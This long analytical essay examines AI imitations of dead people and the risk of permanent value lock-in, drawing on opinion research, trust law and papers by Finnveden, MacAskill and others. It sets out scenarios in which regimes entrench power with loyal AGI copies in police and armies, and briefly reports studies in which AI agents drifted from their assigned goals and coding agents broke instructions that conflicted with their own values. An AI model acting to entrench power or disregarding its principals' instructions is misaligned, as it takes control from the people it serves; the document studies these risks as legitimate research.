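Opinion on same-sex relationships is the main exception. The share of Americans who called sexual relations between two adults of the same sex "not wrong at all" rose from 11.8% in 1973 to 58.3% in 2018. *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships* (Kranjac and Wagmiller, 2021) attributes 57.9% of the change to shifts within cohorts and 37.0% to younger cohorts replacing older ones. From 2002 to 2018, shifts within cohorts accounted for 78.9% of the change. So people can change their views quickly even while many older people are still alive.

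An imitation could be especially misleading on an issue like this. Someone who died in 1990, when 13.6% of Americans gave the accepting answer, might well have changed their mind by 2018 had they lived, as many people of the same age did. An imitation built from their letters would still give the opinion they held in 1990.

On other subjects, changes in opinion seem to depend more on younger generations replacing older ones. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024), in *Opinions on Hard-to-Discuss Topics Change More via Cohort Replacement*, compared 56 survey questions in eight countries between 1981 and 2020. The harder a topic was to talk about, the more of the change came from replacement. They suggest that people rarely hear other views on such topics, or treat their opinions on them as too central to revise. If so, imitations of the dead could have the most effect on subjects that families already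 avoid.

### Counting the voices of the dead

A simple calculation suggests how large the effect could be. Suppose 30% of an older cohort supports a reform, and 70% of the people who succeed them do. Each year 2% of the population dies and is replaced by as many young adults, and nobody changes their mind. After 25 years, half the population is new and support among the living is 50%. After 50 years, everyone is new and support is 70%.

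Now suppose every dead person leaves an imitation that keeps their opinion and has half as much voice in public debate as a living person. After 25 years there are 50 imitations for every 100 living people. Together they have 25 voices, of which 7.5 favour the reform. With the 50 living supporters, the reform has 57.5 voices out of 125, or 46%. After 50 years it has 85 out of 150, or 57%.

| Years | Support among the living | All voices, with half a voice per imitation | All voices, with a tenth of a voice |
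|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 25 | 50% | 46% | 49% |
| 50 | 70% | 57% | 66% |
| 100 | 70% | 60% | 67% |

The last row assumes that later generations also support the reform at 70% and leave imitations of their own. With half a voice per imitation, the reform wins a majority of all voices after about 33 years instead of 25. Because imitations accumulate while the living population stays the same size, the dead's share of the voices grows from a fifth after 25 years to a third after 50 and half after 100.

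The most doubtful assumption is that anyone would count voices this way. Imitations can't vote, and a referendum held after 26 years would pass regardless of what they said. They would delay the reform only if they persuaded living people, or if politicians and editors mistook them for public opinion. But if they were persuasive, support among the living would be lower than the table shows.

It is also unlikely that everyone will leave an imitation, since most people in Iwasaki's survey did not want anyone to recreate them. If one dead person in ten left an imitation with half a voice, the effect would be smaller than in the last column. The people who did leave one might not be typical of their generation either. In *Generational Imprinting*, Keskintürk (2026) studied white Americans' attitudes to the police before and after the killing of George Floyd in 2020, and argues that major events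 divide people within a generation as much as they separate one generation from another. If one side of a divided generation left more imitations than the other, the imitations would misrepresent what that generation thought.

The assumption that nobody changes their mind fits many survey questions over a few years, but it clearly fails for attitudes to same-sex relationships. A gap of 40 points between generations is also large. Attitudes to abortion ranked 237th of Hout's 283 items by amount of change, so on some contested issues there may be little generational change for imitations to slow. The imitations would probably not keep their opinions for 50 years, given how strongly the host model influenced Peng's digital twins.

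### Models that learn from old writing

General-purpose models also learn from the writing of the dead, and far more people consult them than consult imitations of any particular person. In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues used the term "value-lock" for the risk that technology built on language models would keep repeating older, less inclusive ways of thinking after society's views had changed. They doubted that even large companies could afford to retrain their models often enough to keep up. That doubt is now outdated, because leading developers release new models several times a year.

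A new model can still inherit old values. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) cites the 2021 paper in warning that users may absorb values they never chose, which come from a model's training and its developer's decisions. Those developers are alive, so the values users absorb are not only those of the past.

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno are more concerned about a loop in which models learn from what people write, people take advice from models, and later models learn from people whose views the earlier ones have shaped. Printing created a similar loop, because what people read affected what was worth printing next. But that took generations, and historians can trace some of it, whereas conversations with models are mostly private and could have their effect within years. Developers could set aside text from before the spread of AI and keep training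 on it. This would keep AI-influenced writing out of that part of the data but also give more weight to older writers.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) describes this loop mathematically. In its example, 100 people and one AI model all try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes imprecise measurements and tells the model what they now believe. The model combines these beliefs and returns the result to everyone. Each person then treats that result as independent evidence, although it already includes their own opinion. They become too confident and report this confidence back to the model, which passes it on to everyone.

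The result depends on the number of people, multiplied by how much the model trusts each person and by how much each person trusts the model. A trust of 1 means giving someone else's belief as much weight as one's own. If the product is 1 or less, the group eventually finds the right answer. If it is more than 1, the group is certain to settle on a wrong one. With 100 people, a trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough to push the product above 1. The earliest measurements end up with the most weight, because the loop has recycled them the most times. In practice, though, trust in each individual probably falls as a group grows, so a large number of users does not guarantee a wrong answer.

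Qiu and colleagues also simulated 100 people with a small language model and had them consult an AI authority on four topics from an online debating forum. On every topic, the simulated people converged on a view near one end of the range. But the researchers had told the simulated people how much to trust the authority, so the simulation shows how such a loop might work but is weak evidence of how real people behave.

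To study real people, Qiu and colleagues analyzed 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with ChatGPT over about a year, measuring the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in the users' own messages. On their main measure, the trend turned downward after each of three updates to the underlying models. But over the whole period, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant. The researchers call this early-stage evidence and aren't sure what caused the drops. The models they studied are now several generations old.

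If they are right about the cause, frequent retraining is a weaker defence than it seems. Retraining carries users' opinions back into the model, so doing it more often could strengthen this feedback loop. But the loop would mainly entrench the opinions of recent chatbot users, most of whom are alive.

### Assistants that hold people to their earlier views

A personal assistant could slow change by learning its user's preferences too well. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) model a population in which everyone has an assistant that stores a running average of their past values. People learn from changing conditions, while the assistant pulls them back towards the stored average.

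If conditions change at a steady pace, people always lag behind. In the basic version of the model, the assistant multiplies that lag by one plus the ratio of its influence to its updating speed. Both are 0.1 in the standard settings, so the lag doubles. If the influence rises to 0.5, the lag is six times as long as it would be without an assistant. If the updating speed rises to 0.5 instead, the lag is 1.2 times as long.

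The lag can spread to institutions, which Tomašev and colleagues call "double stagnation". If institutions in the model adjust to people's views as fast as people adjust to new conditions, the whole society changes at half the pace that outside pressures alone would produce, even without assistants. Adding assistants on the standard settings slows it to a third of that pace. People in the model also keep using an assistant that agrees with them, even when both are out of date.

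The obvious remedy is for assistants to update faster and influence their users less when those users are falling behind. In one simulation, reducing influence alone was not enough, because the assistant kept its old model of the user and later pulled the user back. Tomašev and colleagues caution that very rapid updating could make people's values swing back and forth.

These results come from mathematics and simulation, with no data from real users. The model also assumes that there is a best set of values for each moment and that people do better by moving towards it. That assumption is plausible for customs that help people work together, but it describes moral progress poorly, since a society can also become crueller. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting social change is sometimes a moral necessity.

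The model concerns living people and their own earlier selves, but it can be extended to the dead by setting the assistant's updating speed to zero, which makes it resemble a static ghost. Under the standard settings, a descendant who kept following its advice would change at a third of the pace of the surrounding conditions and fall further behind each year. Most descendants would presumably notice the gap and stop asking for advice, unless a trust or a family council made consulting the assistant a habit.

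### Books, minorities and updated ghosts

The dead already influence people through books, and few people think libraries should close for that reason. Burke would have seen this influence as a benefit. The evidence from science partly supports this reply. After star scientists died, their papers stayed in libraries and outsiders entered their fields anyway, so the papers alone had not kept them out. An imitation that only searched those papers would probably be just as harmless. One that reviewed new manuscripts and answered critics might bring back some of the discouragement that ended with the scientist's death, although outsiders would have less to fear from offending a chatbot than a living scientist.

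Imitations of the dead could also widen a debate. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point out that AI advice can increase diversity by showing people alternatives they would not otherwise consider. If living people's opinions are converging, as Qiu and colleagues fear, imitations of people who thought differently might help correct shared mistakes. But variety helps only if the added opinions are not too far wrong. If the right answer is 10, guesses of 8 and 12 average to 10, but adding a guess of 2 lowers the average to about 7.

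Slower change would sometimes be good. Between 1973 and 1991, younger Americans were more accepting of same-sex relationships than the people they replaced, but acceptance within cohorts fell and nearly cancelled out the gain. Imitations of tolerant people who had died might have helped to resist that decline. The voices calculation also applies when support for a valuable right is falling. If support is 70% in the older cohort and 30% among its successors, support among the living falls to 30% after 50 years, but support across all voices falls only to 43%.

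Operators may also change what the imitations say, which could remove the delay. A company would probably please its customers by adjusting each imitation to match current opinion. A woman who had opposed the reform all her life might then appear to support it. A group campaigning against the reform would have the opposite incentive, and could leave the imitations of its dead supporters unchanged or make them oppose the reform more strongly.

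## Could past values be fixed permanently?

In the voices calculation, imitations of the dead delay a majority for the reform by about eight years. Some researchers think that much more capable AI could preserve a set of values for millions of years. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the most detailed case for this. The paper first circulated in 2022 and was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI.

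Finnveden and colleagues say global value lock-in happens when the many different values that powerful actors might end up adopting narrow to a much smaller set. From then on, all powerful actors hold values from that set, and it is very unlikely that any powerful actor will adopt values from outside it. Lock-in is permanent if this lasts until the civilisation ends, but the term also covers shorter periods of at least millions of years.

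This definition depends on what powerful people are likely to do, even if they could do otherwise. A world dictator who could give up power tomorrow, but almost certainly never will, has locked in his values. The definition is also hard to meet. If a South Dakota bank consulted Helen's model about her descendants for a thousand years, her values would persist in one trust, but every government and company outside it could still adopt different values.

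### Storing a mind

Finnveden and colleagues assume that someone has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that people could then preserve a detailed record of their values, build institutions that pursue those values faithfully, and stop anything from disrupting those institutions. They claim only that this would be feasible, and mostly leave open whether anyone would do it.

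Writing preserves values only partly. The Bible still influences people, but it records too little for anyone to find out what its writers would have thought about a dilemma that a new technology creates. A stored mind could answer such questions. It might be a whole-brain emulation, if anyone ever builds one, or an AI that had learned people's values by discussing many borderline cases with them. The AI could also use a huge amount of data about those people to predict their views on later questions, which would make it a far more capable version of the founder's AI imitation.

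Keeping such a mind intact is the easiest part. A computer can store several copies of every bit of the software, compare them, and correct any that differ from the majority. Suppose each copy of a bit has a 1% chance of damage before the next check. With three copies, the chance that at least two are wrong is about 1 in 3,400. With five copies, the chance that at least three are wrong is about 1 in 100,000. More efficient error-correcting codes give the same protection with much less extra storage. The institution would also need to keep the data in several distant places, since an earthquake could destroy a whole data centre.

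Error correction guarantees only that the bits stay the same and the program runs correctly. A system that acts in the world must also learn, and Finnveden and colleagues accept that learning could shift its values, as it does people's, even if no data is corrupted.

### Consulting a fresh copy

The main proposed remedy for drift is for the institution to save a copy of the mind before it can change. When a hard case comes up, the institution loads that copy, explains the situation and asks for a decision. Systems with years of experience can handle routine business, but fresher copies check their work and test them in simulated emergencies. The institution resets any system that seems to have drifted.

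Suppose the founder had left a mind of this kind in 2026, and her foundation loaded it in 2126 to ask about online schools. The copy would know nothing of the century in between, so somebody would have to brief it. A briefing that began with the closure of the last village school might produce a different answer from one that began with lonely children. Finnveden and colleagues propose briefing several copies differently, presenting the evidence in different orders, and letting some copies advise on what the others should hear. If the answers still depended on the order, the foundation would learn that her values did not settle the question. This procedure would make it harder for an operator to steer the answer, unless the operator chose all the briefings.

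A briefing can also pass on other systems' mistakes. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested AI agents that had to maximise profits for a fictional hedge fund. Recent agents mostly kept to this goal under pressure to abandon it. But when the researchers gave them the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted from it, they often drifted too. If the foundation briefed the founder's copy with a century of its own decisions, the copy might approve the errors in them.

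### Voting among copies

Finnveden and colleagues also suggest a majority vote among many AI systems with slightly different backgrounds. Suppose five judges each get the founder's values wrong in 10% of cases, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong if three, four or five judges are wrong:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0081 + 0.00045 + 0.00001 ≈ 0.0086

The 10 is the number of ways to pick three judges out of five, and the 5 is the number of ways to pick four. The majority is therefore wrong in about 0.9% of cases, less than a tenth as often as a single judge.

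Whatever misleads one copy of a mind will often mislead the others, so their errors are not independent. Suppose that a shared blind spot makes every copy wrong in 5% of cases, and that in the other 95% each copy errs independently about 5.3% of the time. Each copy is then wrong 10% of the time overall.

| Number of judges | Wrong majority, independent errors | Wrong majority, shared blind spot |
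|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 5.0% |

With the blind spot, adding more copies cannot bring the error rate below 5%. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that, as the number of voters grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the chance of meeting a situation in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

Current models share many errors even when different companies build them. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had three leading models from different companies pick the better of two replies. Each was right 91–93% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time, but it was right only 93.3%. Copies of a single model would probably share even more errors. Two smaller models that differed only in the random seed of their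 training had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39 (where 1 means identical errors), compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

Unanimity among models is also weaker evidence than it looks. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine somewhat older models together gave about as much information as two independent judges. On one set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the models were right only 90.9% of the time when all nine agreed. Nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right more than 99.9% of the time when they all agreed.

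These results don't contradict Finnveden and colleagues, who say only that voting can eliminate drift that is effectively random. But voting cannot correct a mistake in the original imitation of the founder, so an institution could perfectly preserve values its founder never held. If the imitation was too favourable to technology from the start, every copy would share that bias, and voting would only make the answers more consistent.

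### Madison, Hamilton and Stalin

The philosopher William MacAskill applies the argument to political power in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He imagines a dominant country or alliance that wants to make a constitution permanent. It trains an AGI to enforce the constitution, ensures that every military and police AI obeys it, and stores copies of the AGI in several places. From time to time it reloads the original to check that the working versions have kept their goals. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton instead of asking the Supreme Court. In a summary of the paper, *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he adds that the ghosts' views would be "decisive".

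AI copies of Hamilton and Madison might disagree with each other, and each might disagree with the man's later self. In 1791 Hamilton persuaded George Washington to approve a national bank that Madison had opposed in Congress as unconstitutional. In 1816, as president, Madison signed the law creating a second one. A copy of Madison saved in 1791 would probably have rejected that law, and an institution that trusted the copy would have treated the living Madison's change of mind as a departure from his real values.

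MacAskill's other example is Stalin. If he had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s, or train an AGI that closely imitated him, copies of him could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army. MacAskill thinks such a regime could have lasted indefinitely if outsiders had not interfered. In reality, Stalin died in 1953, and his successor, Nikita Khrushchev, denounced him three years later.

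MacAskill calls death a "natural brake" on entrenched values. Evidence on cohort replacement partly supports him, although living people change their minds too. The evidence on dictators is mixed. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite Anders Sandberg's analysis, which suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people did not age. Presumably rivals, rebellions and wars would remove most dictators anyway.

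The copies in the police and army therefore seem more important than Stalin's own immortality. A human dictator depends on supporters who can desert him, and loyal copies would remove that check. But Finnveden and colleagues point out that copies of a human mind could conflict, because each would pursue its own happiness. This risk seems serious with copies of Stalin, who had many of his colleagues killed.

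A regime might fix its values permanently by using an AI that has no ambitions of its own. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, describes a regime that saves a snapshot of a perfectly loyal model and keeps replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. They also expect demand for convincing imitations of politicians, chief executives and dead relatives, so companies may develop the techniques such a regime would need simply to make money. Another of their examples is a treaty that binds two countries' automated armies for ever. Even if both countries came to regret it, nobody could release them, just as nobody can release a person from a promise to someone who has died.

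Rulers could make their power permanent in stages. MacAskill imagines a world government that secures its power for ten years, uses that time to secure another twenty, then another forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". To last forever, the rulers would also have to keep finding ways to make themselves much safer. If each stage has a 10% chance of failure, the regime has only a 35% chance of surviving ten stages and will eventually fall. If the risk starts at 10% and halves at every stage, the chance that it never falls is about 81%.

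### What the argument assumes

All of this depends on AI that can replace people in every essential job, and on a solution to the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The strongest claims also require an institution with uncontested economic and military power.

The first assumption may hold fairly soon. In 2025 MacAskill cited a forecasting site's estimate of a 77% chance of AGI by 2045. Nobody had solved alignment when Finnveden and colleagues wrote, but they think an institution that wanted lock-in would face an easier version of the problem. It would need only human-level systems, could spend heavily on testing them, and could ban competing AI if it was already dominant. They consider their case solid on storage and protection from disruption, but are less certain that an institution could keep its AI faithful.

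An institution with uncontested power could run far more loyal AI systems than there are people, and could in principle assign one to watch each person. Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about stability lasting millions of years on Earth, because an institution could give up economic and technological progress to achieve that stability.

Present imitations are far from this. Their fidelity is uncertain even over a few weeks. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* cites an experiment in which models drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Personas*, instructed seven models to act as people with different levels of ADHD. Over 18 turns the models kept describing themselves the same way, but ratings of their behaviour showed that the persona tended to fade. An imitation of the founder might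 similarly keep professing her values while its advice grew closer to the host model's, and asking it what it values would not reveal the change.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) found that models drifted furthest from their usual character in conversations about emotional problems or AI self-awareness, and stayed close to it when coding or writing. This is only indirect evidence about imitations of past people, because the test measured drift from the models' default character. But grieving relatives are likely to raise emotional subjects with these imitations.

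The host model's values also affect whether past values stay fixed. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), coding agents were much more likely to break instructions that conflicted with the model's strong values, such as privacy and security, than instructions that supported them. A current commercial model instructed to act as Stalin would therefore probably become less like Stalin over time.

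Restarting the conversation removes much of this drift. An operator could also store the model's parameters and never upgrade it, which would keep the imitation of the founder the same for as long as anyone could run it. But the model would fall further behind newer systems every year. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that a dominant institution in this position might have to stop everyone else from developing better AI.

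### Learning and reflection

Robin Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), an economist's review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, criticises the idea of lock-in. Hanson argues that immortality does not make values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive everyone in them, yet their values often change greatly. Software can in principle last for ever, but in practice it "consistently rots". Hanson also doubts that an AGI will keep its values in a separate part of the system that learning does not change.

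Finnveden and colleagues are unsure about that too, which is why they rely on resets. The history of firms and nations shows how many things can change an institution's values, but not whether resets would work, because firms and nations cannot reload their founders. One difficulty is that concepts change. The founder's copy might know what she meant by a school in 2026, yet have no clear answer about whether children who learn at home from AI tutors and meet only to play sport are attending one. The foundation would then have to extend her values or refuse to decide. An institution that feared such cases enough could try to prevent them by halting philosophical and technological progress.

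People and AI systems that start from different values might also come to agree if they reflect for long enough. Finnveden and colleagues accept this possibility, for instance if there are objective moral truths. Institutions that kept reflecting would then behave similarly whatever their founders had believed. An institution could preserve different values only by refusing to examine certain arguments.

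Resets make this kind of agreement less likely. A copy that has thought about a question for a year may reach a conclusion that a fresh copy rejects. If the institution trusts the fresh copy, it loses that year of thinking. The founder's foundation could then keep consulting her 2026 values forever without learning what she might have come to value.

### Competition

Competition may be harder to remove than ageing as a cause of social change. Karnofsky's *Weak point in “most important century”* (2021) lists reasons past rulers could not keep their societies from changing, including death, new generations, disorder and natural disasters. He thinks that technology could greatly reduce all of these, but that rival societies could still attack one another. An institution that keeps to an old plan while its rivals adopt better methods may lose customers, territory or wars. A reader of MacAskill's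 summary similarly asked whether immortal institutions with conflicting values would still undergo natural selection.

Karnofsky suggests three ways military competition could end. The first country to develop powerful AI might gain too large a lead for anyone to challenge. The major powers might divide up the galaxy and agree not to attack one another. Or space settlements might be much easier to defend than to attack. Even if competition continues, it may not preserve a variety of values, because the most productive and aggressive beings could dominate everywhere. Values would then converge on those that help beings compete, and what any founder wanted would hardly matter.

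The philosopher Eric Schliesser doubts that the political conditions for lock-in will arise. In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), he points out that a key premise of the 2022 argument is that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution, which would amount to near world peace. This is a good objection to lock-in by agreement, but lock-in might also happen if one power conquered or outgrew the others. MacAskill considers it reasonably likely that a single dominant power or alliance will emerge in the decades after AGI. Schliesser adds that writing, which preserved old ideas for thousands of years, also caused an explosion of new ones. AI might do the same if enough different people control it.

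Charities and family trusts face less competitive pressure. A foundation with an endowment has no customers to lose, so it can follow an outdated plan until its money runs out. A dead person's values might therefore last longer in a small foundation that funds schools than in a software company or an army, but the foundation would have too little power to lock those values in globally.

### Do the effects wash out?

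MacAskill argues that constant change in the past does not guarantee constant change in the future, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always settles in one slot. He expects new technology to remove some of the main causes of change, such as the deaths of rulers and disruptive inventions. He is replying to a common objection to planning for the distant future, that later events will eventually erase the effects of anything people do now.

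Finnveden and colleagues add that even a small yearly chance of entering a stable state becomes large over time. If the chance is 0.1% a year, a society has a 63% chance of entering one within 1,000 years and a 99% chance within 5,000. But this assumes that the society can never leave. If it also has a 0.1% chance each year of leaving, it will be locked in only about half the time in the long run. The calculation therefore shows only that permanent lock-in would be hard to avoid if it were possible.

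MacAskill is not confident that the events he describes will happen. He estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, will fall by about a third this century. He bases this estimate on personal judgment rather than data.

### Stability worth having

Some stability could protect good institutions. Finnveden and colleagues give basic human rights and liberal democracy as examples, and note that a society may need some permanent rules to prevent anyone from locking in bad values. They suggest an institution might resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection.

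The effect of such an institution depends heavily on whether it preserves a procedure or its founders' opinions. The United States Constitution lets later generations amend it, but it barred any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress ban the import of enslaved people. An AGI that protected the amendment procedure would have enforced the abolition of slavery after the states ratified it in 1865, while one that protected the compromises the framers accepted in 1787 might have blocked it. In an interview with Wiblin recorded in February 2026, MacAskill argued that making today's best guesses permanent could lock in errors that nobody can yet see.

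Hanson thinks that attempts to protect moral progress could lead to lock-in. In his book, MacAskill favours a long period of reflection, with limits on competition between countries, before humanity makes any irreversible choice. Hanson objects that any central power able to enforce those limits could also make its own values permanent. An AGI strong enough to defend the amendment procedure against every army on Earth could ignore the amendments, and nobody could make it comply.

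## Which safeguards would keep the living in charge, and at what cost?

No rule could restrain an AGI that could defeat every army. Today's AI imitations are much easier to limit, because somebody has to pay for their computing, and most of their influence passes through trustees, managers and relatives who can refuse. The table lists the main safeguards, the routes of influence each would limit, and who could use them.

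| Safeguard | Routes it limits | Who can trigger it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | Deciding and holding resources, and advice if the term covers it | Nobody has to act | In law for property, untried for imitations |
| Renewal by the living | Whatever the renewal covers | Beneficiaries, by doing nothing | In law for some old claims on land |
| Advice that never binds | Deciding | The trustee, by refusing | In law for letters of wishes |
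| Power to amend | Deciding and advising | A court, or sometimes a trustee | In law for trusts, untried for an imitation's instructions |
| Bar on owning or voting | Holding resources and deciding | Courts and regulators | Partly in law |
| Shutdown power | All four | Named people or a court | Courts can stop companies, but no special rule exists |
| Retirement procedures | Speaking and advising | Relatives, or a period of disuse | Proposed |
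| Disclosure of updates | None directly | Anyone entitled to see the record | Proposed |

### Fixed terms

Restoring the old rule against perpetuities, as Catanzaro seems to want, would not affect advice. The American Law Institute's two-generation limit is better designed, because it ends the whole trust instead of only testing when people's interests vest. In Waggoner's example, a settlor has two children and four grandchildren, one born after the settlor's death. When the last grandchild dies at 88, the settlor has fifty living descendants, and a court ends the trust and divides the money among the branches of the family.

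This limit would not have helped Sam, Helen's great-grandson, who wanted $150,000 to train as a boatbuilder. If Helen's youngest grandchild is five when she dies in 2026 and also lives to 88, the trust ends in 2109, so the bank would still consult her model when Sam applies in 2080. The limit is also only a recommendation, and Texas has since done the opposite by adopting its 300-year period.

*Which the Deader Hand?*, a law review article opposing the institute's limit, argues that perpetuity rules are too crude for the job and that modern law has dealt with many of the old problems in other ways. That is a reasonable objection to ending a whole trust because the imitation advising it causes problems. A separate expiry date for the imitation would be more precise. Helen's trust could continue, but the bank would stop consulting her model after twenty years, close to Jefferson's figure of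 nineteen.

The right time limit probably depends on the ghost's purpose. Morris and Brubaker suggest short lifespans for ghosts that help people grieve or settle an estate, and longer or indefinite ones for education and archives. A museum's imitation of a painter could then outlast one that advises on the painter's money.

An operator could evade an expiry date by having the model answer thousands of hypothetical requests in its last year and giving the bank the answers as a handbook. The handbook would be a fixed text and would go out of date as a will does. A worse evasion would be to train a new model on those answers and sell it as the bank's own software, so the rule would have to cover successors trained on an imitation's output. Expiry would also remove some good advice on an arbitrary date, although the family could still read Helen's letters.

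### Renewal by living people

Fixed terms would be less wasteful if the living could renew them. *Disciplining the Dead Hand of Copyright* (Van Houweling, 2017) includes recording requirements and the later termination of obsolete interests, along with fixed time limits, among the ways to restrict long-distance control of property. Several American states already cancel certain old claims on land unless someone records them again within a few decades.

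If an imitation's role lapses unless people renew it, they can end it without organising a campaign. This answers Jefferson's complaint that bad laws survive because repeal is difficult. But how well it works depends on how freely people vote. Suppose the adult descendants in families like Helen's vote every ten years. If families decline to renew one time in five, only about 11% of imitations would survive ten votes (0.8¹⁰). If deference to the dead reduces refusals to one in fifty, about 82% would survive (0.98¹⁰).

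English heirs habitually renewed the strict settlement, which suggests that the living could defer strongly to the dead. A bank that earned fees for running the model would also have a reason to encourage renewal. Descendants in a silent trust might not know they had a vote, so a renewal rule would need to guarantee them notice. The rule would also sometimes end useful arrangements because people forgot to renew them.

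### Advice that never binds

A legislature could declare that no trust, charter or contract may make an imitation's answers binding. Trustees could then reject those answers without asking anyone, and a founder could no longer take an endowment away from a schools foundation for ignoring her model. The rule would not restrict public speech, and would prevent little good. It would mainly hurt settlors who had reason to distrust their trustees and wanted, for example, to stop a bank trustee from putting the family's money into its own expensive funds, though an ordinary written instruction could usually do that.

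However, the line between advising and deciding is not always clear. The Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a model law for American trustees, lets them delegate investment work to an agent, who must take reasonable care. *From Prudent Man to Prudent Machine* points out that the act does not define "agent". Software can't owe anyone a duty of care, so a trustee who always follows its advice may have delegated the work to something that nobody can hold responsible.

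Advice can also decide the outcome in practice even when it isn't legally binding, as it did when the bank's officer considered Sam's request. It might help if the law protected trustees from liability for departing from an imitation's advice, provided they had considered the request properly. It might also help to require the officer to write down her own view before seeing the model's answer, so that there would at least be a record of when the answer changed her mind.

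Suppose the bank handles 100 requests, and the officer's first view matches the model's in 80 of them. In the other 20, the bank ends up following the model 19 times. Its decisions therefore match the model's advice in 99 cases, but this is a poor measure of the model's influence, because the officer would have decided 80 of them the same way anyway. The 19 reversals are more informative, but the model may have found something the officer missed, so a court or auditor would need to read her reasons. If she wrote only that Helen would have disapproved, the model was in effect making the decisions.

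No trustee is known to have tried this procedure with an imitation. It would make small payments slower and more expensive, so a bank might reasonably use it only for payments above a certain sum. An officer could evade it by guessing the model's advice and recording that as her own first view. The bank could detect this more easily if it occasionally asked for the view of a second officer who never sees the model's advice.

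### A power to amend

An imitation could keep a charitable purpose from ever failing by continually adapting it, so a power modelled on cy pres would need another trigger, such as serious harm to living people or the passing of a set number of years. The court could then limit the subjects the imitation advises on, correct its instructions, or free the trustees from having to consult it.

Trustees of private trusts may not need a court. Waggoner expects trustees of perpetual trusts to rely mainly on decanting. Under the American Law Institute's rules, a trustee must stay within the scope of the power to decant and respect the beneficiaries' interests. In Helen's case, the bank might be able to decant her money into a trust whose terms leave out the model.

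The most serious danger is that the living will claim the dead agreed. Courts have found general charitable intent even where it was improbable, and an AI imitation of the dead person would make such a claim more convincing. An operator could keep adjusting Helen's model until its output favoured the change his clients wanted, then show that output to the judge. The American Law Institute's limit also requires the judge to stay as close as possible to the settlor's plan, which gives both sides a reason to produce favourable answers from a model.

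A better rule would have the court overrule Helen openly. If a judge in 2080 finds that her dislike of people who change careers is harming her descendants, the judge could state in the order that the living have set it aside, without claiming that she would have done the same. The model should keep its old answer, marked as overruled, so that later readers can see both her view and the decision against it.

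A power to amend also threatens unpopular purposes. A judge might have closed Mill's hospital for sick animals in its first decade, before it had a fair chance to prove its worth. A settlor could try to deter amendments with a clause that sends the money elsewhere if a court makes one. Lawmakers would have to make such clauses unenforceable.

### A bar on owning assets and casting votes

This bar partly exists already. Software generally cannot hold legal title to property, and Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws denying legal personhood to AI. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires directors to be natural persons, so an imitation cannot join those companies' boards. Nobody has given Lam's "perpetual vote" to the dead.

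These rules mostly govern who holds a title or an office, but an imitation can have control without either, as it would through the company in Murphy and Hirsch's proposal. Suppose Helen's trust also held 60% of the shares in a family firm, and a trust director had to vote them as her model advised. The model could then choose the firm's board without owning any shares. To prevent this, a law would have to void any promise to use an owner's or shareholder's rights as an imitation directs.

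Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, raised the dead-hand problem at a 2026 panel on generative ghosts. Worth magazine's report on the panel calls a ghost with a will, a brokerage account and a set of instructions "an economic actor".

Barring imitations from owning property would have fairly minor drawbacks. Morris and Brubaker imagine a dead author's ghost that writes new books and supports the author's descendants, perhaps in place of life insurance. Under the bar, this could still happen if the descendants owned the royalties. An imitation couldn't pay for its own upkeep, which might matter for an archive of a dying language after its last speakers had died, but a charity could pay instead. Morris and Brubaker also warn that widespread economic activity by ghosts could affect living people's wages and jobs, so allowing it has drawbacks too.

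The rule would be hardest to enforce against the self-funding agent that Hu and Long describe. They report that some services already accept cryptocurrency for the use of AI models without requiring an account. A court could order exchanges and other businesses not to deal with a particular agent, but it would need to find every such business within its jurisdiction, and others would be abroad.

### Switching imitations off

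Morris and Brubaker suggest an emergency override that could disable a ghost temporarily or permanently. It is meant for ghosts that hackers have taken over, or that an abusive person designed to keep harassing the family. Shutdown is the only safeguard that can stop all four routes of influence at once, so it matters a great deal who controls it.

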